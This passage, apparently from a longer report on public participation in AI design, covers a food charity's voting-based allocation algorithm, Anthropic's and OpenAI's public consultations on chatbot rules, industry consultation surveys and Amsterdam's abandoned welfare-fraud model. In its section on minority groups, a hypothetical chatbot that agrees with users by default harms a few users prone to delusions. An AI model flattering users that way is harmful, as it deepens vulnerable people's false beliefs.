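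The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. For the fourteen people with full results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. But the method of asking affected what people seemed to value. One staff member thought about her daily work and favoured short drives when she compared pairs, but favoured poor areas when she wrote rules. She kept the fitted model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his rules because he thought a policy should come from principles, although they predicted fewer of his answers (76%, against 90% for the fitted model). When the two models disagree, it is hard to say which better reflects a person's real values.

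### Counting the votes

For each donation, the software uses each person's model to rank the eligible organisations, then combines the rankings by Borda count. In a ranking of *m* organisations, the first gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. The software multiplies these points by the person's weight and adds up each organisation's points across all the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

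Here is an invented example with three options: a pantry nearby, a shelter further away that has had no food for twelve weeks, and a kitchen slightly further still in a very poor area. The weights come from the study.

| Group | Weight | First choice (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | Pantry | Shelter | Kitchen |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |
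| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Kitchen | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Kitchen | Shelter | Pantry |

The pantry gets 2 × 46 points from the staff and 2 × 19 from the volunteers, for a total of 130. The kitchen gets 89 and the shelter 81, so the pantry wins. If all four groups had a weight of 25 and their judgements stayed the same, the kitchen would win with 125 points, ahead of the pantry with 100 and the shelter with 75. If the staff's weight falls and the other groups share the difference in proportion to their current weights, the winner changes once the staff's weight drops below about 32%.

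To set the actual weights, the researchers asked the participants how much each group's opinion should count and averaged the answers. All but one thought the groups should have different weights. Thirteen of fifteen put the staff first, since they run the operation and know it best, and nearly everyone, including the donors, put the donors last or joint last. The researchers then split each group's votes evenly among its members, so the three employees had about 15 votes each and the eight people from recipient organisations had 3 each.

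Choosing these weights was as much a choice of objective as choosing between cost and illness as a target. The staff's models put more weight on travel time and the last donation than other people's did, so giving the staff 46% of the vote moved the system towards shorter drives. The participants made this choice openly and gave reasons for it, which helps. But no clients of the recipient organisations took part, so the people who would eat the food had no votes, although the count included a model from an employee of an animal shelter. Lee and colleagues relied on the recipient organisations' staff to speak for the clients and planned to include clients later. They explain that clients generally knew nothing of how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them.

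Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because it tolerates errors in the models. Procaccia's lecture outlines a theorem that errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to swap two options whose true scores are far enough apart. But the theorem assumes that the errors are random. If comparing pairs makes many people think about driving, as it did with the staff member, the errors all point the same way and adding more voters will not cancel them out.

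### Fairness, distance and use

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfectly equal and 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
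| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing at random would have given a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm got most of the way to an even spread, and it also shortened the drives. The trade-off that had worried the charity did not appear in this test, but the deliveries were simulated. The researchers left out organisations that were closed or did not take that kind of food, but could not check whether the rest would have accepted the food or whether a volunteer would have made the trip.

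The comparison also can't show how much the voting contributed, because the dispatchers were choosing from memory while the algorithm considered every eligible organisation each time. A formula that one employee wrote in an afternoon might have done nearly as well. What the participants learned from the voting is better evidence for it. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time, but found from their models that many did not. She realised she had been hearing from the ones who complained. The participants thought that including several groups made the algorithm fairer. Still, one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

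When the paper came out, the charity was not yet using the system. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool that grew out of work with Lee. Food Rescue Hero is the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and its partners in other cities use. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are close to the donor or have not had a donation for a while. A dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue says it helps spread donations to newer and underserved organisations.

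The description mentions no personal models and no vote. The tool also leaves out food insecurity data, which nobody collects consistently in all the places where the platform operates. That is a sensible reason, but the ranking now rests on distance and the last donation, the two factors that the staff had weighted more heavily than everyone else did, and omits the poverty and food access that mattered so much to the disappointed volunteer. Lee's laboratory at the University of Texas is still working on the original idea and looking for ways to scale it up with an international food rescue organisation, according to UT Austin's *Current Projects*.

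### How a small group gets outvoted

Suppose a hundred people vote on whether a chatbot should agree with its users by default. Ninety-five of them find agreement slightly more pleasant, a gain of 1 each. The other five are prone to delusions and would lose 15 each. Agreement wins the vote 95 to 5. It also wins if everyone's gains and losses are averaged, because the total gain of 95 exceeds the total loss of 75. A Borda count doesn't measure the size of the loss, since it uses only the order in which people rank the options.

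Giving the five people more weight is a clumsy solution. When there are two options and everyone else prefers the other one, the five need more than half of the total weight to win. With that much weight, they would also decide every other question, such as how long the answers should be.

A veto, like the value dams described earlier, is more precise, because it blocks one option and leaves every other question to the vote. A minimum guarantee also limits what the vote can do. The food charity could promise that no organisation will wait more than twelve weeks, send food first to any close to that limit, and let the models rank the others. In both cases, somebody has to decide beforehand which groups to protect and how much.

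Another remedy is to require agreement across groups. One way to measure this is to multiply together the share of each group that agrees. The table shows two invented statements, with 80 people in the larger group and 20 in the smaller.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

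Statement A wins on overall agreement, but B wins on the product. Using the product protects the smaller group only if its members are counted as a group. People who have been through a mental health crisis may vote like everyone else on most questions, and if so, software that groups people by their votes will not identify them as a separate group.

Procaccia's lecture covers a newer approach, generative social choice, in which a language model both writes the statements and estimates how much each person would like them. To choose five principles for a hundred people, the software could look for the statement that pleases some group of twenty the most, set those twenty aside, and repeat with the remaining eighty. Twenty people who share a concern then have a good chance of getting a principle of their own, even if the other eighty don't care about it, though a group of five still has no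 such protection.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used agreement across groups when it asked the public for rules in 2023. It trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff normally write. During training, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and these judgements become a reward signal.

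Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to "help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements, and could add their own, on Polis, an online platform for surveying large groups. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues then kept the statements that had support across the groups, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

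They compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on ordinary tasks. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model refused to answer. This is good evidence that a company can train on principles from the public without making the model less capable.

However, Anthropic used only one of the publicly voted principles in the models that followed, according to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025), even though it had acknowledged that the two constitutions overlapped little. Peter and Devlin class the project as consultation because participants had no power over the final model. They also object that it sought a single set of general principles and so left little room for people who disagree. A principle that suits both a chatbot for voters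 and a video game character, two of their examples, is likely to be rather vague.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI's researchers selected prompts on which people might reasonably differ and showed participants four possible answers to each. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria.

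To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had one of OpenAI's own models rank the same answers according to the document. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, guessing would score 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it sounds. The company also notes that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's tastes rather than from the document's rules.

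The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the document, particularly those that apply across its whole platform.

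Some of OpenAI's caution was reasonable. A person who judges one political message has no reason to think about what happens when a chatbot writes millions of them. Someone asked whether adults should be able to get erotica may not consider children's safety unless the question mentions it. But these are reasons to ask better questions. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted them.

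OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that the survey followed pilots with around 1,000 people, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec* the company says it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

### What is lost when experience becomes data

OpenAI tried two ways of turning people's answers into proposals. In one, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes. In the other, a model identified patterns of disagreement and drafted changes automatically. For one conversation, the researcher could infer that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI expects to need automation as it consults more people, so such omissions could become more common.

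Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run participatory projects and turn what participants say into material for machine learning. Among them were Haiyi Zhu and Aaron Halfaker, from the Wikipedia projects. Many found it difficult to turn participants' stories and problems into the examples a model needs, which must have a fixed format and a fixed set of labels. The people running the project had usually chosen the labels, and some participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to which label to use.

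Suppose a woman says she stopped going to a food pantry because it mostly had bread, which her diabetic son can't eat much of. The food charity's eight factors would record that a common type of donation reached an organisation in a poor area, but not why she stopped going. At 412 Food Rescue, a dispatcher can still make up for some of what the factors miss. One employee liked the system because a person might know, for instance, which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them. If the charity removed the dispatcher to save money, it would lose that knowledge too.

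The interviewees found it hard to involve people who are affected by a system but don't use it. One, whose project was about diagnostic tools, said they were "nowhere near" having patients take part in developing the algorithm. Another questioned whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included at all. Cooper and Zafiroglu had looked for projects with a good reputation for collaboration, so ordinary projects may well do worse. The two researchers did not interview any participants, who might have noticed other losses.

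In one of the largest recent projects, participants had more say in the categories. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montréal on an AI system that generates images of public spaces. The organisations proposed 634 concepts of what makes a place good, which the project reduced to six criteria. People then compared pairs of images on these criteria 37,710 times, and Mushkani used the comparisons to retrain an image generator.

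In a later workshop, residents preferred the retrained model's images in 700 judgements and the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The retrained model therefore wins 70% of the time if the neutral answers are discarded, as a company looking for a winner might do, but only a third of the time if they are kept. Mushkani argues that neutral and conflicting answers are a sign that people need to talk, and that a city should record them instead of reducing everything to a single score. In the thesis's other studies, structured discussion reduced disagreement on some criteria, but some disagreement remained. Somebody still has to choose, because the city can build only one version of the street, but a council that chooses after a public discussion is easier to hold to account than a formula.

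### What the public was not asked

Even a perfect record of people's answers covers only the questions they were asked. In *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* (2020), Robertson and Salehi discuss software that assigns pupils to schools and argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice. Parents can rank the schools in their city, but they cannot use the ranking to ask for better schools.

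Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a chatbot should behave, but neither company asked what it should cost, whether it should carry advertising or how hard the company should try to bring users back. Anthropic's participants could add their own statements, but the company had invited them to pick rules for the chatbot rather than for the business.

The public came slightly closer to having a say over release in a 2023 pilot that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, members of the American public ranked the risks of AI, and the ranking was supposed to inform OpenAI's tests of its models and its criteria for releasing them. Advising on criteria gives people much less power than deciding whether to release a particular model. Local experts did have that power in some projects in the global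 South that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, where they tested the model themselves and decided whether it was good enough to use.

Companies have a fair reason not to put their prices to a vote, because people who bear none of the costs will tend to vote for a free product with no advertisements, and a company that obeyed them might not survive. But a survey can include the costs by asking, for example, whether people would rather have ads or fewer free messages, a choice OpenAI already gives its free users individually. It could also ask whether the company should release the version that brings more people back each day or the one that more people say, after a month, has helped them. Soon after OpenAI published its survey, its managers set their "Code Orange" goal for daily users, and people's rankings of chatbot answers had no bearing on it.

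## How companies consult people in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked roughly a thousand members of the public how a chatbot should behave. Other companies that build AI consult outsiders mostly during ordinary product development, through interviews, prototypes and usability tests. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared this routine work with what official guidance recommends.

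The researchers first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the White House science office and Amnesty International, but excluded guidance written by companies. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders to give them more decision-making power. The same number wanted to better understand the setting in which a system will work, and 22 wanted to anticipate risks. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, asking most questions about one system that each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. The practitioners' reasons for consulting people were rather different from those in the guidance.

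| Reason for consulting people | Practitioners who chose it |
|---|---|
| To understand their needs | 58% |
| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To fit customers' expectations better | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give agency to the people the system affects | 11% |

The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because people who cared about involving stakeholders were more likely to sign up for a study about it. Most participants were men in the UK. Ninety-nine of the 130 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific has no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions. Only ten people were interviewed, so 80% of interviewees is eight people.

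### How an objective survives consultation

A company can consult many people without changing its system's objective. For example, a firm might sell home-care agencies scheduling software that plans each carer's round to minimise travel time, even though many of the elderly clients would rather see the same carer every day.

1. The firm invites agency managers and a few carers. It does not invite clients, who neither buy the software nor use it.
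2. It waits until it has a working prototype, by which time the engineers have built the route planner around travel time.
3. It asks whether the screens are clear.
4. One carer writes that clients get upset when a stranger turns up. The researcher who sorts the comments has no category for this and files it under "notifications".
5. A designer suggests that the planner should try to keep carers and clients together. The product manager has promised the agencies 10% less mileage, and says no.

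The finished product texts each client the name of the next stranger they will see. This is an improvement, and nobody acted in bad faith. The firm can truthfully say that it consulted people, but the system's objective is still to minimize travel time.

### Who gets invited

In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 58% of practitioners had involved typical end users and 23% had involved outside experts in the field. While 32% said that their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said that their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. At least about six in seven practitioners whose systems affected the public had therefore not involved it.

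Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group. However, only about five of the 130 practitioners had involved the public at all, and a test on so few people could easily miss a real difference.

Developers, senior executives and lawyers most often decided whom to consult. Only 14% of practitioners said somebody responsible for ethics had a say, and 9% named researchers who study how people use the product. But commercial pressure isn't the only reason projects consult a narrow range of people. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 published AI projects that described themselves as participatory, many of them academic. In 74 of them, the project's leaders chose the participants. One researcher told them that the team had started with whoever was easy to contact and had left out the people the project was meant to benefit.

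*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. In these studies, some companies that wanted to consult people from marginalised groups struggled to recruit them because of restrictions on collecting data about ethnicity and similar characteristics. Some managers were also reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders.

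One study in the review, by Jakesch and colleagues, suggests that even a conscientious team would often guess wrong about what people it hasn't consulted would say. They compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public tended to care most about safety and privacy.

### When, and on which questions

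The practitioners in the survey mostly involved outsiders by having them try a prototype (42%) or by testing how easy the system was to use (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement came late, and one said it began as soon as there was something to "give away or show". By then a team has usually settled what the system is for, though it can still change details of the interface.

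None of the ten had set a system's objective jointly with its intended users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that the objective came from their own management or from a customer's. Three did consult outsiders to check whether an objective they had been given was worth pursuing. These outsiders had limited influence, since they could question the company's idea but could not propose their own. They still had much more influence over the objective than a usability test would have given them.

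Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 published projects and found much the same pattern. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80. In eight, they helped to shape the system's scope and purpose, and in eight they had some input into the model itself, such as its features, its objective or the cut-off for a decision. None of the projects allowed participants to conclude that AI was the wrong solution, because each had begun as an AI project.

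In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder to classify recent research and found that most of it informs or consults people instead of sharing control with them. They also found that papers often leave unclear how much power participants had. For example, "We designed the tool with nurses" could mean that nurses decided what it should predict, or that they picked the colour of the alerts.

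A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), looks far more encouraging. It maps 131 participatory projects worldwide and records the stages at which people took part. A project could count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects with participation |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
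| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

The difference between Mushkani's 85 projects and Delgado's eight doesn't show that practice improved enormously in three years. Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence decisions, and excluded those that did nothing beyond user testing. The map also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, and universities and non-profits lead many of the projects. The map does show that people can take part in defining the problem, and that dozens of organisations have arranged this. But even in these projects, people rarely take part in training or developing the model, so a community may agree on the problem and then have no part in choosing the target variable that stands for it.

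### Who interprets the answers

The person who turns what people say into a decision usually works for the company. The go-betweens whom Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed lost much of what participants had told them because a model needs fixed labels. Other distortions come from self-interest. Seven of Kallina's ten interviewees said that findings from outsiders could contradict what their managers or colleagues already believed about the product. "People are managing egos and careers," one said. Another described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

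*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar story from interviews with nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts, held in the months around the launch of ChatGPT. A practitioner at a large company recalled a well-funded participatory project in which the team was told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. Two anecdotes can't show how common this is, though it is telling that researchers heard nearly the same thing in separate studies.

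Academics do this too. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) cites examples from Corbett and colleagues of projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. The participants were properly informed and agreed to take part, so checking for consent would not have revealed the problem.

Teams have to interpret what participants tell them, and participants can be mistaken about what a system does. One safeguard is to go back and ask participants whether the team has understood them. Only 18 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues analysed described meeting the same participants more than once, so most of the other teams probably never asked.

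### Who can overrule them

Eight of Kallina's ten interviewees said what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. Managers would do "a bit", the interviewee said, "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". Nearly half of the interviewees said the hard part was persuading colleagues to act on the findings.

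Performance targets explain much of this. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that performance measures "come from the top of the organization, and then trickle down", so anyone who wants participants' concerns to count has to argue for them against a metric that managers already track. With GPT-4o, OpenAI put such metrics ahead of its own expert testers' concerns, and outsiders have less influence than employees do.

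Managers are sometimes right to overrule participants. A dozen people in a workshop don't see the budget and may want something that would hurt other users. In the home-care example, keeping carers and clients together might mean fewer visits for everyone. But a manager can usually reject a finding without telling the participants why, or even that it was rejected, so they can't challenge a bad reason.

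### What changed after 2022

The lab staff whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of public participation. One thought companies had a duty to involve the public, and another called it good business, because a product that meets people's needs makes more money. But when the researchers asked which methods they had used, most listed methods they had only heard of. They most often mentioned asking outside experts for feedback on a product. Two suggested that releasing a model openly might count as participation, but that is a very loose use of the word, since people who download a finished model had no say in what it was built to do.

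Interviewees described several obstacles to participation. It takes time and money before it produces anything useful, and few staff had the training for it. Nobody was specifically responsible for it, so a team that tried it rarely passed on what it had learned. Companies had little reason to publish their methods, which one interviewee thought they might regard as intellectual property. It is also much harder for people to say anything useful about a general-purpose model, which might do almost anything, than about a tool that screens benefit claims. One company had brought members of the public together to discuss AI models in general, and found the results too unfocused to use.

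Groves and colleagues concluded that labs were probably doing very little participation, because most of their interviewees were already interested in it and still knew of few examples. That finding is now out of date. The surveys by Anthropic and OpenAI avoided the difficulty of asking people about AI in general by asking about specific rules and answers. Deng and colleagues find that companies elsewhere in the industry have created specialist roles for responsible AI. Since 2023, more of them have also involved users in testing, auditing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

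The timing of consultation has changed much less. Companies still tend to consult users after the main features are final, and often indirectly, through staff who pass on their views. Some teams now think about bias when they first formulate a problem, which the CarCorp team never openly did, but mostly the staff think about affected people without asking them. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but its findings are unflattering to the industry. Its main weakness is that few of the studies deal with generative AI, so it offers little evidence about the companies that now matter most.

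Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, offer a more structural explanation. They identify three points at which participation and commercial AI pull apart:

- **Where development happens.** A company develops a system centrally and sells it everywhere, while participatory methods spread the work among the communities concerned.
- **Who the public is.** A company deals with a public it can calculate, such as its users or a sample that matches the census. Participatory projects often work with people who identify themselves as a group, as the drivers in the Uber audit did.
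- **Why anyone asks.** Companies value public input for what it does for the product, while the participatory tradition holds that people should have a say in any case. The two agree until the input stops being useful to the company.

Young and colleagues think these tensions can be resolved. Companies could run AI at a global scale only because somebody paid for the infrastructure, and participation would need its own investment. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, cite a project in which people without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. The project is good evidence that many people can participate, but it is less relevant to the question of control, because the contributors were not trying to change the objective of a company that has to please its customers. Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that any community process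 could extend to the training of the largest models, which can cost over a billion dollars, and they concentrate on systems adapted from those models for particular purposes.

### Participation-washing

A French protest poster from May 1968 read "I participate, you participate, he participates", and so on, ending with "they profit". *Power to the People?* (2022) uses it as a warning to AI researchers who are enthusiastic about participation. Consulting people to appear legitimate while giving them no influence over the decision is now called participation-washing.

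Sloane and colleagues, who applied the idea to AI, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In participation as work, people contribute labour that a system needs, often without anyone recognising it as labour. As Groves and colleagues summarise the argument, a project may claim to value a marginalised community's expertise while extracting work from its members. The company then gets both the work and the credit for being inclusive. A workshop participant who spends an afternoon explaining how a benefits form confuses people, for example, is doing work that a consultant would charge for.

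Data annotators label examples or judge a model's answers. Their judgements are used to train the model, so in one sense they take part in AI development more directly than any focus group. But the company writes the instructions and chooses the labels. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe tight deadlines, poor conditions, especially in the global South, and few ways for annotators to object to biased instructions. Many annotators work for outside vendors and have no direct contact with the team building the model. Some companies have begun to revise pay and offer mental health support, which improves the job but gives annotators no more say over what the model learns to do.

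Better pay would also solve only half of the problem for workshop participants. It would address the exploitation, but a company could pay participants generously and still ignore everything they said. Volunteers who control a project, meanwhile, may be glad to do the work unpaid. Whether a consultation amounts to participation-washing depends on what the participants were able to change and what the company claims about their influence.

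Most of the consultation that Kallina and colleagues found is not participation-washing. A firm that runs a usability test and describes it as one is not deceiving anyone, but it is participation-washing if the firm cites the test as proof that the community shaped the product. Kallina and colleagues suggest separate names for different kinds of involvement, and would reserve "participatory development" for projects that include affected non-users and at-risk groups. The name would be more useful if companies also had to state which decisions those people could change.

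The criticism may also discourage companies from consulting people at all. Many of the lab staff in *Going public* worried about exploiting people or treating them as tokens, and two used the term "participation washing" unprompted when describing what held them back. If a team consults no one for fear of doing it badly, affected people lose even the small influence that a bad consultation might have given them.

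### What late consultation can catch

One practitioner defended modest efforts to consult people, telling Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, "but I would argue it's better than nothing". The same person said that full participation would require people to come to the office and make every decision, and "they don't have a life to live".

Some evidence supports this view. The studies in Deng and colleagues' review report that users who test and red-team a system find unusual cases that staff might overlook. Some companies now include users' reports of problems in formal audits, which can reveal harms nobody thought to test for. Kallina and colleagues criticise current practice but still rate its contribution to anticipating risks as "medium", though only for the limited range of people companies involve. They rate its contribution to redistributing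 power as "very low". Late feedback also helped the designers of the Mozilla cookie sidebar and the Wikipedia recruiting tool.

The evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts of what helped. Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments, and the review gives no figures for how many harms consultation prevented or how much it improved a product. It also does not test whether a token consultation can be worse than none, for instance by giving managers an excuse to ignore later complaints.

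Late consultation probably works better for some kinds of harm than for others. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Welsh but not in English, a Welsh-speaking tester can find the fault, and the company can fix it without giving up anything it wants. The home-care clients' complaint is different because the software is doing what the firm built it to do. A tester can report the distress, but fixing it would mean accepting longer journeys, and the firm has already sold the software on the promise of shorter ones by the time the tester sees the prototype.

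## Projects with at-risk groups and what became of them

The home-care firm is invented, but several real projects involving at-risk groups have detailed public records. For each project, it is worth asking whom the organisers consulted and at what stage, whether those people could refuse, and whether the objective changed.

### Amsterdam's welfare check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse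 Reports and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from start to finish.

The city was under pressure to control fraud and public spending, and nobody stood to make a profit. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find faults in a higher share of those it did investigate. One document projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. Applicants would also benefit from fewer pointless investigations. The city also had to avoid repeating a recent disaster, in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021.

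The designers worked through these steps:

1. They took 3,400 past investigations and trained the model to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.
2. They settled on 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.
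3. They chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who first checked whether the flag made sense. Another employee made the final decision on the benefit.
4. They picked a measure of fairness, tested the model on recent applications, corrected it, and ran a live pilot.

The fourth step involved a value judgement that no one could make from the numbers alone. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the city's first model on four measures.

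| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, and harder on Dutch applicants on the measure in the third row. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, no correction can equalise all the measures at once. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is a defensible reason.

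City staff presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after the work began. The advisory council's 15 members included welfare recipients and advocates. The city reduced the number of variables and dropped age partly because of the council's comments. But after three meetings the members were still opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. That figure somewhat understates what the model was meant to find, since it looked for faulty applications of all kinds. The city continued the project, which its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved.

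Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right that no version of the system would have satisfied the council, but its members were objecting to the purpose, and the city had offered to change the inputs. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, wanted the city to deal with living costs, paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a different objective when he asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

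### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the first tests, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team then reweighted the training data so that faulty applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and sound ones for more. This removed most of the gap on the test data, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

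These gains disappeared in the 2023 pilot, when the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Some of the difference could be chance in a sample of this size, but de Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

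According to Lighthouse Reports, the extra flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people. For example, suppose a profile appears in 56 of every 1,000 faulty applications and 44 of every 1,000 sound ones. In training data split evenly between the two, an application with that profile scores 56/(56 + 44) = 0.56. If 700 of 10,000 real applications are faulty, about 39 of those will fit the profile, along with about 409 of the 9,300 sound ones, so the true chance of a fault in an application with that profile is around 9%. A higher cut-off could have fixed the extra flags, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

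In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. He said later that he would have struggled to justify a pilot with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimated the project's cost at roughly €535,000. The Participation Council got the outcome it had requested 20 months earlier, but the deciding factors were the pilot's results and the political risk. The work went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

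In January 2024 the elected city council abolished the Participation Council. According to the municipality's notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, and nothing in the record shows that the abolition was connected to it. Under the rules for a successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city must weigh advice that arrives on time, but the new body has no veto. Former members of the old council may not join, so that other people can have a turn. *Citizen panel*, a guide to public participation from openresearch.amsterdam, credits the old council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but omits that it had asked the city to stop.

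Amsterdam had no shareholders, consulted a standing body of affected people, and gave journalists its code, yet it kept its objective despite every objection. Removing the profit motive therefore does not by itself give affected people control, and a company that copied Amsterdam's process should not expect it to give them more control than it did there. But the city did publish its failure and stop the project, because an official had to answer to elected politicians. A vendor with a signed contract and a confidential model would have had less reason to do either.

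### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

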